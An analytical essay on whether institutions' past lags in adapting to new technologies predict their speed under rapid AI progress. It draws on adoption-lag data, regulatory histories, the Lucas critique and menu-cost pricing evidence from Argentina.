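# Do institutions' past speeds of adaptation predict their speed under fast technological change?

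## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Legislatures, courts and regulatory agencies usually adapt to a new technology only after people have been using it for some time. The American sociologist William Ogburn named this delay "cultural lag" in 1922. In *William Fielding Ogburn*, Duncan (1959) summarized the idea that technology often changes before institutions do, and that where invention is continual, new lags appear as old ones disappear. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), a paper on AI-driven robots, uses a more recent term, the "pacing problem", to describe how law and institutions adapt more slowly than technology changes and fall further behind.

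This old observation now bears on policy for artificial intelligence (AI). Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed speed limits in legislation. A *pacing rule* limits how fast AI capability may grow, and basing one on the speed of institutions requires a number of years. History seems to offer that number. Institutions took about N years to adapt to earlier technologies, the reasoning goes, so AI should move slowly enough to give them N years.

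This reasoning relies on an unstated assumption that the delay would have been the same had the earlier technology changed faster. Suppose an agency took ten years to regulate a product. The studies, hearings and lawsuits may have needed ten years however fast the product changed. Or the product may have changed so slowly that nobody saw a reason to hurry, and under pressure the agency would have finished in three. It is also possible that a faster-changing product would have brought so many new hazards at once that the agency never caught up. The historical record would show a ten-year delay in all three cases.

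An *endogenous lag* is a delay whose length depends on how fast the underlying technology changes. The question is whether institutional lags are endogenous and, if so, whether faster change shortens or lengthens them, and by how much.

### Lag, pace and gap

The *lag* is the time from a change in technology to a working institutional response. A small case from consumer safety shows that it is hard to measure.

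Some companies sell sets of small, powerful magnets for amusement, and children swallow them. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimates that emergency rooms treated 26,600 magnet ingestions from 2010 through 2021. The agency set a mandatory standard for magnet sets in 2014, but a federal appeals court overturned it in 2016, and ingestions rose again. The agency proposed a broader rule on January 10, 2022, and the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal, published the final version on September 21.

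The agency took four years to reach a binding rule and twelve to reach the replacement, counting from 2010, the first year of its injury estimate. It took a little over eight months from formally proposing the replacement to publishing it. These figures describe the same agency and the same hazard, so a lag can be interpreted only if its start and end points are given.

The *pace* is how fast the technology changes, in a stated unit per year. For magnets, the unit could be new designs on sale. The *gap* is how far the technology has moved on by the time the response works. At a steady pace, the gap is the pace multiplied by the lag. If makers bring out five new designs a year and the agency needs four years, the gap is twenty designs.

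The gap often matters more than the lag. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei complains that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a whole country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. His worry is about the gap, since few people would mind Congress taking several years if the technology hardly changed in that time.

Multiplying the starting pace of change by the lag underestimates the gap if the pace is rising. For example, if a technology starts at one unit of change a year and its pace doubles every year, the gap after a three-year lag is about ten units, while the multiplication gives three.

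### Load and capacity

An agency usually has more than one product to consider. Its *load* is the rate at which matters needing a decision reach it, and its *capacity* is the highest rate at which it can deal with them properly. *Overload* occurs when load approaches or exceeds capacity, and delays or errors then grow faster than the load itself. An office that can finish two rules a year but receives three falls one rule further behind each year. After ten years it has a backlog of ten rules, which would take five years to clear before it could start on a new one.

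Real capacity is hard to observe because an institution's output shows only the minimum it is capable of. According to Claims Journal (2012), the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued 47 workplace rules in the 1980s and 1990s and only 11 more by the spring of 2012, a fall from more than two a year to fewer than one. An agency that finishes one rule a year may be unable to do more, or it may not want to.

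GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that OSHA took between 15 months and 19 years to develop and issue a standard from 1981 to 2010, with an average of more than seven years. Experts and officials attributed the delays to added procedural requirements, a demanding standard of judicial review and shifting priorities. When OSHA shifted its attention to one standard, it took attention away from several others, so a short lag on one matter can lengthen the lag on others.

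The seven-year average also excludes standards that OSHA had not finished. One was for silica dust, which causes a crippling lung disease. OSHA had been studying it since 1974 and by 2012, 38 years later, still had not published a proposed rule.

*Compression* is the shortening of a lag under pressure. An institution can compress a lag by doing steps in parallel instead of in sequence, by spending more, or by dropping steps. For example, the law allows OSHA to issue emergency temporary standards for urgent hazards outside its usual process. Dropping a step may also remove a safeguard.

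### The lag elasticity

A single formula can hold all of these possibilities. Let L0 be the lag that followed some earlier technology and p0 the pace of that technology. If the pace had been p instead, then

**lag = L0 × (p / p0)^e**

The exponent e is the *lag elasticity*, the percentage change in the lag when the pace rises by one percent. If e is zero, the lag is fixed. Faster change shortens the lag if e is negative and lengthens it if e is positive. Because the gap is pace times lag, it equals p0 × L0 × (p / p0)^(1+e), which is proportional to p^(1+e).

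Suppose the lag is ten years, and one unit of change is the amount that used to happen in a year at the old pace. The gap is then ten units. Now suppose the pace rises tenfold.

| Lag elasticity (e) | New lag | New gap | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 100 units | tenfold |
| −2/3 | about 2.15 years | about 21.5 units | about 2.15 times |
| −1 | 1 year | 10 units | none |
| +0.3, as an example of e above 0 | about 20 years | about 200 units | about twentyfold |

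The middle rows show that an institution can speed up and still fall further behind. At −2/3, a value that simple models of costly adjustment produce, it has become more than four times as fast as it was, but the gap has grown. The gap holds steady only at −1 and shrinks only below −1.

Even a steady gap may be too wide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic harm from AI, warns that even if control grows as fast as capability, it still gives poor protection when the safeguards were inadequate at the start. An institution that ran ten units behind a harmless product might also run ten units behind a dangerous one, with a much worse result even though e is the same.

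The value of e can also change as the pace rises. Suppose an agency has a ten-year lag. When the pace triples, it hires staff and cuts meetings, and the lag falls to five years. When the pace reaches ten times the old level, the agency has more cases than it can handle, and the lag rises to fifteen years. The value of e is about −0.6 over the first increase in pace and about +0.9 over the second. Someone who applied the formula using only the first increase would have predicted a lag of a little over two years at the tenfold pace. An estimate of e therefore applies only to the range of paces it came from, and the pace of AI may well lie outside the range of the earlier cases.

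### First response, working response and quality

People who call an institution fast or slow can mean when it first acted, when it did something that worked, or how good the result was. Economists have long made similar distinctions. Econlib's *What do you mean by policy lags* lists the textbook kinds: a recognition lag before anyone notices the problem, an implementation lag before anyone acts, and an impact lag before the action has an effect. It adds that even the impact lag is ambiguous, because a central bank can take steps to ease or tighten policy well before its policy stance actually changes.

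In Liu's definition, a governance lag ends when a response changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment program or delivers material support. The definition usefully excludes public statements and preliminary consultations. But a review can run for years without changing anything outside the agency. By the stricter definition of lag used above, opening one is only a first response.

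Liu's scheme also distinguishes three lags. The observational lag lasts until a technology's effects become reliably visible, the institutional lag begins once somebody has verified a signal, and the distributive lag lasts until help reaches the workers or regions that need it. An agency could do well on the institutional lag and still do badly overall if it reacts promptly to every deployment it sees but sees only a small share of them.

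The magnet rules show why "working" is hard to define. The CPSC's *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn Saric* reports that estimated ingestions were lowest "by far" in 2014–2016, while the first rule was in force. The 2014 rule therefore seems to have worked as protection for children, but it failed as law. The court faulted the short period of injury data behind it and doubted whether the agency had shown that the rule was essential. The agency answered in 2022 with data from before, during and after the first rule, which nobody could have had in 2014. Waiting for better evidence would have lengthened the lag, but the rule issued without it lasted two years.

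Policymakers face the same bind with AI on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A short lag is therefore not necessarily a good sign. An institution that halves its lag by issuing rules that courts strike down or companies ignore has sped up its first response but may have delayed its working response.

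The vocabulary itself is also open to objection. Briggle and Mitcham point out in their encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* that culture sometimes changes before technology does, and that talk of "lagging" suggests institutions ought simply to catch up. The objection is fair, because a legislature may consider a new technology and sensibly decide to leave the law alone. Measuring a lag therefore requires someone to judge what response was needed, and two observers who disagree about that will report different lags for the same events.

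### Three candidate answers

Under the *fixed-lag* answer, e is near zero. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) state this answer perhaps most clearly in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. They note that if every process sped up together, history would follow the same course in less time (e = −1 in the terms above). But better machines do not make people think or confer ten times faster, and many institutions have "rigid schedules". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for instance, must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a better comparison is a century of ordinary length in which everyone is awake for only an hour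 and forty minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument fits notice periods and human thinking time very well. But a thought experiment cannot settle the empirical question of how much of a seven-year rulemaking consists of those things and how much is idle waiting. They also acknowledge that AI advisers might help a good deal.

The *compression* answer is that e is negative, because urgency, money or better tools shorten the work. Amodei's example is the regulatory pipeline for drugs, which typically takes a candidate seven to eight years. Drugs with larger effects need smaller trials and can qualify for accelerated approval, so some of the advances AI brings would shorten review without any reform.

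On the *breakdown* answer, e is positive, at least beyond some pace. Amodei also worries that without reform, the flood of new drug candidates would "jam or overload" the system. The two claims are compatible, since each drug could need less review while the number of drugs grows by more than enough to offset the savings. In 1970 the writer Alvin Toffler made a broader argument, which he called "future shock", that human beings can respond to change only at a limited pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that moving workers between industries may also cost more when the change is fast.

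A list of past lags gives a typical value for L0. It tells us nothing about e unless somebody also measured the pace of each technology, and even then technologies such as railways and radio differ in much besides speed. Models show what value of e follows from assumptions about costs or queues, but not whether those assumptions hold for a particular agency. Experiments and workload statistics come closest to a clean test because researchers can compare the same kind of work under light and heavy loads, though findings about clerks with deadlines may not apply to parliaments.

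Wars and epidemics show how short a lag can get when one problem has nearly all the money and attention, so they are weak evidence of how fast institutions would respond to ten such problems at once. The record of institutions dealing with AI is the most direct evidence, but it covers the shortest period. Like OSHA's average, it makes institutions look faster than they are, because it doesn't yet include responses that will take ten years.

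## What the historical record of lags can show

The longest data series on lags measure how long countries took to start using a technology, not how long their institutions took to govern it. They are still useful because they cover two centuries and because adoption depends partly on institutions.

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies, including steamships, telephones and MRI scanners, in 166 countries. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. The average was 45 years.

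Few countries recorded the year they first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from later statistics. Use of a technology climbs steeply soon after it arrives and then levels off, so a country where use is still climbing steeply probably started late. In their 2008 draft, they estimate that steam and motor ships were first used in the United States in 1813, in Argentina in 1868, in Japan in 1901 and in Nigeria in 1959. Counted from the first US steamboat patent in 1788, the lags run from 25 to 171 years. The method often fails, and Comin and Hobijn discarded nearly a third of their estimates because those dates fell more than ten years before the technology was invented.

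*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) added recent digital and energy technologies and found an average of 41 years. All three averages rely on the same historical database and nearly the same method, so they don't independently confirm each other.

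The averages also conceal a large change over time. These are some of Comin and Mestieri's estimates:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 years |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years |
| Fertilizer | 1910 | 43 years |
| Synthetic fiber | 1931 | 29 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
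| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |

Newer technologies arrived sooner after their invention. Across all 25 technologies, the lag falls by about 1.1 percent for each later year of invention, which halves it in about 65 years. The fall is uneven, though, and a recent invention date does not guarantee a short lag. The telegraph and fertilizer have nearly the same lag despite being invented 75 years apart, and Fink and colleagues estimate an average lag of 56 years for solar power, which they date from 1954.

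The trend also depends on whether the lag ends when a country first uses a technology or when it uses the technology heavily. Comin and Mestieri measured how heavily each country used a technology once it had arrived. Poorer countries caught up with Western ones in arrival times but fell further behind in use, which averaged 47 percent of the Western level.

### Steamboats, cars and aircraft

Histories of regulation bear more directly on the question, but they require even more choices about dates. The table below gives two possible end points for each of three technologies. All the events took place in the United States except Karl Benz's German patent.

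| Technology | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 1807, Robert Fulton's commercial service | 1838, federal law on boiler inspections | 31 years |
| Steamboats | 1807 | 1852, federal law on pressure tests and licensed engineers | 45 years |
| Cars | 1886, Benz's patent | 1901, Connecticut's speed limit | 15 years |
| Cars | 1886 | 1966, federal vehicle safety law | 80 years |
| Aircraft | 1903, the Wright brothers' flight | 1911, Connecticut's law on licensing pilots | 8 years |
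| Aircraft | 1903 | 1926, federal law on pilots and aircraft | about 22 years |

Governments appear to have become steadily quicker if the lags are measured to the earlier end points (31, 15 and 8 years), but the later end points show no trend (45, 80 and 22 years). Both sets of dates are defensible. The 1838 steamboat law required inspections but gave inspectors no proper standard, and boilers kept exploding, so 1852 is a better date for a working response. Even 1852 is on the early side, because the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded in 1865 and killed more than a thousand people.

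The lag before federal safety regulation was shorter for aircraft than for cars. The fast pace of aircraft technology could explain the difference, but the industries' attitudes could explain it equally well. The aviation industry asked for the 1926 law because its leaders believed that aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety rules. Carmakers had no wish for such rules in 1966.

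Genetically modified crops take about 16.5 years on average to go from discovery to regulatory approval, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. That period includes developing the crop and adapting it to local soil, climate and pests, so it is a poor measure of how long regulators took.

### Why the downward trend does not reveal the effect of pace

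Adoption lags shortened over two centuries in which technology, by most accounts, sped up. This is not enough to conclude that the lag elasticity e is negative, because these studies recorded each technology's year of invention, not its pace, and much else changed over the same period.

The trend in lags alone does not determine e, even if rising pace caused the whole decline of 1.1 percent a year. If pace rose by 1 percent a year, e is about −1.1, and the gap between technology and user shrank slightly as change sped up. If pace rose by 3 percent a year, e is about −0.4, and the gap grew.

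Comparing countries is more informative, because the world frontier of a technology advances at the same speed for every country. Lags still differ enormously, as the steamship dates show. According to the 2008 draft, Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan often adopted technologies from before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but adopted those invented since 1950 about as fast as rich countries. Japan sped up similarly after its political revolution of the 1860s. Since the frontier was no faster for these countries than for the ones they overtook, something at home had changed.

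Older technologies can also help newer ones spread. WIPO reports that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, and attributes this to existing digital infrastructure. The speed came from decades of spending on cables, phones and computers, and a product that was improving slowly could have spread just as fast.

The economic models behind the estimates do not settle the matter either. In the 2008 draft, adopting a production method becomes cheaper, relative to what it earns, as the frontier moves past it, so adopters wait until the frontier is a certain distance ahead. If the frontier moves twice as fast, the wait is half as long, so e is −1. But this result follows from the formula Comin and Hobijn chose for the cost of adoption. They chose it partly because it lets the model economy grow steadily, and they did not test it. Comin and Mestieri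 took each lag as given.

### Faults in the record as a sample

Using past lags as a guide requires deciding when each technology began. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973 and find an average lag of 37 years. The lag would be more than a century if counted from around 1900, when electric cars were already on American streets, and about two years if counted from 2008, when Tesla delivered its first Roadster. WIPO's comparison has the same weakness, since it counts the telegraph's roughly four decades from invention but ChatGPT's few days from release. The transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, dates from 2017, so a count from invention would give more than five years. For AI as a whole, the count could start at the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gave the field its name, or at the release of ChatGPT.

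A lag can be measured only once an adaptation is complete. Suppose regulators dealt with three hazards after three, five and seven years, and two others have been waiting for twenty. The average completed lag is five years. Counting the two unfinished cases as twenty years each, the minimum possible, raises the average to eleven. A fair estimate needs to include open cases, like OSHA's silica standard in the previous section, which a list of laws passed leaves out.

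This fault also exaggerates the downward trend. Fink and colleagues' data end in 2023, so no country can show a lag of more than 14 years for 4G mobile networks, which they date from 2009. Their average 4G lag of two years is based on 32 of the 139 countries. The data may not yet include slow adopters of 4G, whereas slow adopters of steamships had time to appear. The choice of technologies adds another bias. Comin and Mestieri started from a database of 104 technologies and kept 25 major ones with wide coverage in rich and poor countries. They assume that these represent all inventions of the period, but a technology that failed to spread because governments or users never adapted to it was unlikely to be selected.

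Institutions also slow technology down, so a long lag in institutional adaptation can be a cause of slow technological change. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament freed light vehicles from these limits only in 1896. This 31-year lag was part of the reason British road vehicles improved slowly, so the slow law and the slow improvement are not independent observations. Institutions can also speed a technology up. WIPO reports that genetically modified cotton took roughly ten years to cover 80 percent of cropland in the United States but five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had streamlined its approvals.

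This two-way causation can produce a false estimate of e. If pace has no effect on lags but slow approval holds technologies back, slow technologies will tend to have long lags and fast ones short lags. A statistician who treats pace as the cause will report a negative e and wrongly expect institutions to adapt faster when AI advances faster.

Finally, institutions tend to do little for a long time and then a great deal at once, though an average lag suggests steady work. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call this pattern *punctuated equilibrium*. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) tested it on changes in public spending in many Western democracies. If budgets responded smoothly to many small influences, the changes would roughly follow a bell curve, with plenty of moderate changes and almost no huge ones. They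 instead found a power function, in which doubling the size of a change divides its frequency by a fixed factor. Most changes were tiny, and very large ones were far more common than a bell curve would predict. The pattern held in both presidential and parliamentary systems.

The curve's heavy tails are more certain than its exact shape. *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, a later methodological article, points out that L-kurtosis, a statistic common in this research, identifies heavy tails in general but does not clearly indicate which function fits best. Judging lags does not require knowing the exact function, but budgets measure money rather than delay, so the finding is only indirect evidence about how lags behave.

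A long lag can end in a short burst of action, as it did with car safety. Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, his attack on the industry, in November 1965, and President Johnson signed the federal safety law ten months later, in September 1966. That was 80 years after Benz's patent, but Congress didn't need 80 years to write the law. The average lag doesn't show whether faster change would have brought the burst forward by causing more deaths sooner, or made no difference because Congress was waiting for a scandal.

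### The Lucas critique

Even if somebody fixed all these faults and produced a reliable average lag, applying it to a faster technology would be risky, for a reason the economist Robert Lucas set out in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976).

Economists at the time estimated equations from past data and used them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas pointed out that these equations summarize people's decisions, such as how much households spend and firms invest. Those decisions depend on people's expectations, including about what the government will do. A new policy changes those expectations and therefore people's decisions, so the old equations no longer describe how people behave.

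One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The standard method assumed that firms would treat any credit as permanent. But if they know that the credit typically lasts one year and then disappears for five, they will hurry to buy while it is available. With plausible figures for interest and depreciation, Lucas calculated that switching the credit on would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. He expected a somewhat smaller ratio if firms adjusted gradually, but the error would still be large.

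An agency's ten-year lag also results from decisions. Officials decided how many people to assign and how much evidence to wait for, companies decided whether to sue, and legislators decided whether to set a deadline. They made these choices while the product was changing slowly, and faster change would give each of them reasons to choose differently. The critique does not establish whether the lag would shorten or lengthen. Officials might hurry, but if each extra month on the market is worth more to a company, it has more reason to delay them in court.

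A pacing rule is itself a policy, so the critique applies to it too. If a government slows AI to give regulators the ten years they took in the past, they may plan to take ten years again. They would then take ten years even if they could have adapted in four, and the historical estimate would seem correct.

Lucas accepted that the old equations often forecast well over short periods. By the same reasoning, a past lag may be a decent guide to the next product that changes at the usual speed. For larger changes, he proposed estimating how behavior varies with policy, which he thought was possible where people know and understand the policy rule. The equivalent for lags is to estimate e.

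### Which parts of a lag carry over

Lucas's critique applies only to the parts of a lag that people would choose differently if the pace of change were different. Lucas made a similar distinction in his example on inflation. A seller who sees a price rise has to guess whether customers want more of that particular good or whether all prices are rising. The seller's response depends partly on how easily goods can be stored and work postponed, which Lucas expected to stay fairly stable over time. It also depends on how erratic the general price level has been, which policy can change.

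Lags also have parts that stay stable however fast technology changes. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years. A major federal rule normally has to wait 60 days after publication before it takes effect. An American doctor spends four years in medical school and at least three in residency, so a regulator who needs more doctors must wait years for new ones to be trained. Chronic silicosis, the lung disease behind OSHA's silica standard, usually appears only after ten or more years of exposure.

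As the pace of change rises, even a small fixed part of a lag eventually makes up most of it. Suppose a ten-year lag has two fixed years and eight chosen ones, and the chosen part shrinks in exact proportion as the pace rises. With one unit of change a year, the gap starts at ten units.

| Pace | Fixed part | Chosen part | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit a year | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years | 10 units |
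| 10 units a year | 2 years | 0.8 years | 2.8 years | 28 units |
| 100 units a year | 2 years | 0.08 years | 2.08 years | 208 units |

The value of e is about −0.55 over the first tenfold increase in pace but about −0.13 over the second, because almost nothing is left to shorten. Extending the first value to the highest pace would give a lag of about nine months, but the true lag is two years.

The historical averages do not separate the two parts, but a rough check is possible for some lags. A 60-day public comment period and a 60-day wait before a rule takes effect add up to four months, about a twentieth of OSHA's seven-year average. Some of the remainder is also unavoidable, because studies and hearings take time even when everyone wants to finish, but treating most of the seven years as fixed would require evidence beyond these legal waiting periods.

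Some of the fixed parts of a lag are fixed only under current law. US agencies may skip the comment period when they show "good cause", and many parliamentary systems can call early elections. No law can shorten the years silicosis takes to appear, but an agency can act earlier if it is willing to rely on animal studies or on what doctors know about similar dusts.

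## Models and data in which faster change shortens the lag

The example with two fixed and eight chosen years assumed that if technology moved faster, officials would shorten the chosen part of the lag in exact proportion. That was only a convenient guess. Economists have worked out how much the lag shortens for a simpler decision, when a shop should change its prices during inflation. They have also tested their answer in a country where inflation fell from nearly 5,000 percent a year to below zero.

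### The cost of updating and the cost of waiting

When prices in general are rising, a shop that leaves its own price alone gets cheaper every month relative to its competitors. Changing the price takes work, even if that only means choosing a new one and relabeling the shelves. Economists call this a *menu cost*, after a restaurant's cost of printing new menus. Eytan Sheshinski and Yoram Weiss published a standard menu-cost model in 1977. Sheshinski, Tishler and Weiss (1981), in *Inflation, Costs of Adjustment, and the Amplitude of Real Price Changes*, restate its prediction that a firm facing steady inflation will change its price periodically. The firm leaves its price alone until it has fallen to a lower limit relative to other prices, then raises it to an upper limit and waits again.

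The same reasoning applies to anyone who pays a fixed cost for each update, regardless of its size. Suppose an agency publishes technical guidance on a technology that changes at pace p. If the agency updates the guidance every T years at a cost of c each time, it spends c/T a year. It also suffers a loss whenever the guidance doesn't match the technology. In the model, this yearly loss is B times the square of the mismatch, so doubling the mismatch quadruples the loss.

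The agency does best to aim each update at the middle of the coming period. The guidance then starts pT/2 ahead of the technology and ends pT/2 behind it, and the square of the mismatch averages p²T²/12. The total cost per year is

**c/T + B p² T²/12**

A longer interval saves on updates but adds to the mismatch. At the best interval, the two effects of waiting slightly longer cancel out, so c/T² = B p² T/6, which gives

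**T³ = 6c / (B p²)**

The best interval, T, is therefore proportional to p^(−2/3), which explains the −2/3 in the earlier table of elasticities. The distance the technology covers between updates, pT, grows as p^(1/3).

Many agencies can write guidance only for technology that already exists. Their guidance matches the technology at the start of each period and is pT behind by the end. For a given T, the average squared mismatch is then four times as large. This makes the best interval about 37 percent shorter, but it is still proportional to p^(−2/3). On average, T/2 passes between a change in the technology and the next update, so the lag has the same elasticity as the interval.

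If c is 36, B is 1 and the pace is one unit a year, the agency's best interval is six years. The table shows what happens if the pace rises tenfold and the agency keeps its old interval, keeps its old gap, or chooses the best interval for the new pace.

| Pace | Agency's choice | Interval | Distance between updates | Yearly cost of updates | Yearly loss from mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
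| 1 | Best interval | 6 years | 6 units | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | Old interval | 6 years | 60 units | 6 | 300 | 306 |
| 10 | Old gap | 0.6 years | 6 units | 60 | 3 | 63 |
| 10 | Best interval | 1.29 years | 12.9 units | 27.8 | 13.9 | 41.8 |

Keeping the old schedule is disastrous, but preventing the gap from growing at all isn't worth the effort. Even an agency with enough staff and no political opposition would choose to let the gap roughly double.

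The value −2/3 depends on how harm grows with the gap. If harm is proportional to the gap, the same calculation gives −1/2, and if it grows with the cube of the gap, −3/4. If the gap does no harm until it reaches a threshold and causes a disaster beyond it, the agency will update whenever the gap comes close to the threshold, and e is −1. The gap does not shrink in any of these cases. Under the squared loss, each update would have to cost a tenth as much to hold the gap steady when change is ten times faster.

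### Argentine prices, 1988 to 1997

Inflation suits a test of this model because it is measured every month, whereas the studies of steamships and telephones lacked such a measure of the pace of change. *From Hyperinflation to Stable Prices* (Alvarez, Beraja and colleagues, 2019) used the records behind Argentina's consumer price index. From December 1988 to September 1997, government staff visited shops in Buenos Aires every two weeks or every month and recorded 8.6 million prices for 506 goods and services, which accounted for about 84 percent of household spending. Inflation was almost 5,000 percent in 1989 and 1,500 percent in 1990. The government brought it down with a stabilization plan in 1991, and after 1992 prices hardly rose and sometimes fell.

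For each period, Alvarez and colleagues calculated how often shops changed their prices and compared this with later inflation, measured over the time a new price typically lasted. A price lasted about a week in the hyperinflation of mid-1989 and about half a year after 1993.

Once inflation exceeded roughly 14 percent a year, the frequency of price changes rose with inflation, with an elasticity of 0.53 when all goods are pooled and 0.68 for the median industry. (The 14 percent threshold is where the fitted curve bends and has no meaning in the theory.) The interval between changes is the inverse of their frequency, so e was between about −0.5 and −0.7, with the model's prediction near the stronger end. With an elasticity of 0.53, a tenfold rise in inflation makes firms about 3.4 times as quick to change prices, so the gap triples. In the model, the same rise makes them 4.6 times as quick.

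The result holds up fairly well. Visits to shops every two weeks miss some price changes when shops reprice every few days, so Alvarez and colleagues repeated the estimate without the periods when inflation was above 200 percent. They got 0.63 with one measure of frequency and 0.48 with another. Studies of the United States, the euro area, Mexico, Poland, Israel and Norway had found similar frequencies of price changes at similar rates of inflation. Brazilian firms changed prices more often than Argentine ones but responded to high inflation with a similar elasticity. The weakest point is that the theory compares economies where inflation has long been steady, and Argentina's had not been. But a simulation of an economy with a similar fall in inflation gave much the same results.

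When shops update at different times, some have just raised the price of a good while others are about to, so the spread of prices for that good reflects how far typical shops are from the price they want. In the data, the spread did not vary with inflation when inflation was low, but at very high inflation it rose with inflation, with an elasticity of about one-third. The model predicts this elasticity, although a different way of fitting the curve gives a lower one.

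This spread in prices causes economic losses because buyers respond to price differences unrelated to what the goods cost to make. Alvarez and colleagues estimated the loss at about 1.5 percent of the economy's output a year when inflation is 100 percent, and about 8.5 percent when it is 500 percent. These figures leave out the cost of changing the prices. Argentine firms adjusted their prices much faster, but the remaining gap still caused large losses.

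### Why slow periods hide the response

At low inflation, the inflation rate had almost no effect on how often firms changed prices. A rise from zero to 1 percent a year increased the frequency by only 0.04 percent. An economist who had seen only the stable years would have concluded that e is zero. Prices lasted about 4.5 months at zero inflation, so this economist would have predicted the same for a hyperinflation, when prices actually lasted a week.

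When inflation is low, the response doesn't show up in the number of price changes because firms have other reasons to change prices. Suppose that 20 of every 100 shops change a price each month because of something in their own business, such as a cheaper supplier or a higher rent, and that 10 raise it and 10 cut it. Mild inflation leads one more shop to raise its price and one fewer to cut it, so there are 11 increases and 9 cuts, but still 20 changes in total. The Argentine data fit this pattern. When inflation was near zero, changes in the balance between increases and cuts accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the variation in inflation.

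High inflation outweighs these private reasons. Nearly all price changes become increases, and products whose prices used to behave very differently become alike. Alvarez and colleagues ranked narrow groups of standard goods, such as citrus fruits, by how long their prices lasted. When inflation was below 10 percent a year, prices at the 90th percentile lasted 14 months longer than those at the 10th. When inflation was above 500 percent, the difference was about two and a half weeks.

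Institutions can revise their rules for reasons unrelated to technology. A legislature may reopen a law after a scandal or a change of government, and an agency's timetable depends on its budget and on who runs it. While the technology changes slowly, these factors determine when nearly all revisions happen. The resulting lags would be long, irregular and unrelated to the pace of the technology, even in an institution that would respond strongly if the technology changed much faster.

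An estimate of e near zero from slow technologies is therefore weak evidence for the fixed-lag answer. It is also no evidence for the compression answer, because an institution with a rigid schedule would leave the same flat record. Examining the content of revisions as well as their timing might distinguish the two. If a growing share of an agency's revisions deal with new technology while the total stays constant, the agency is responding to the pace of change as shops respond to mild inflation.

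### A forecast that was too slow

A fitted model should predict better than a trend line because it can include both the private shocks and the cost of updating. Montag and Villar (2026), in *Post-Pandemic Price Flexibility in the U.S.*, chose the menu cost and the size of firms' private shocks so that their model matched US consumer prices from 1988 to 2019, when inflation was mostly low. They then compared the model's predictions with what firms did after inflation rose sharply in 2021.

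In the model, the share of prices that change in a month rises from about 10 percent to 14 percent as annual inflation goes from zero to 10 percent. Actual inflation peaked at 9.0 percent in June 2022. The actual share rose from about 10 percent before the pandemic to a peak of just over 20 percent in early 2022. The model correctly predicted that firms would change prices more often, but it predicted less than half of the increase. Its predictions were much closer for the high inflation around 1980.

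Much of the error came from price cuts, which became slightly more common although the model predicted they would become rarer. This suggests that shocks specific to individual firms had grown during the pandemic. When Montag and Villar refitted the model to the years after 2020, the typical shock rose from 3.8 to 4.4 percent and the menu cost fell from 1.9 to 1.6 percent of a firm's revenue. Even the refitted model could not reproduce how sharply the frequency of price changes rose and fell within those years.

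Lucas's critique is a reason to prefer this kind of model, which starts from people's goals, to a trend line. But the parts of the model that were assumed to be stable also changed. The same could happen with a forecast of institutional lags, making it too long or too short. A crisis may make updates easier if it leads officials to suspend procedures, or harder if it divides the legislature.

Some economic models hold the frequency of price changes constant, so firms can respond to inflation only by making larger changes. Montag and Villar point out that these models fit the period even worse. But they might suit some public bodies better than they suit shops. A government that passes one budget a year can make larger changes in each budget when events speed up, but it still has to wait a year for the next one.

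### From prices to laws

A shop can change a price in a minute without asking anyone and change it back the next day, whereas a law takes months or years to pass, needs the agreement of many people and is hard to repeal. Whether the −2/3 result also holds for laws depends on which of these differences matter in the model.

A higher update cost does not by itself weaken the analogy much, because it lengthens the best interval between updates without changing the interval's elasticity with respect to pace. The interval is proportional to the cube root of the update cost, c, so a thousandfold increase in cost makes it ten times as long.

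When updating is harder, updates should also be rarer and larger, and American politics seems to fit this pattern. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) compared 15 sets of US data, including stock prices, election results, congressional hearings, laws and budgets. The harder an institution made it to reach a decision, the more strongly its record showed punctuated equilibrium, in which long periods of little change are broken by large shifts.

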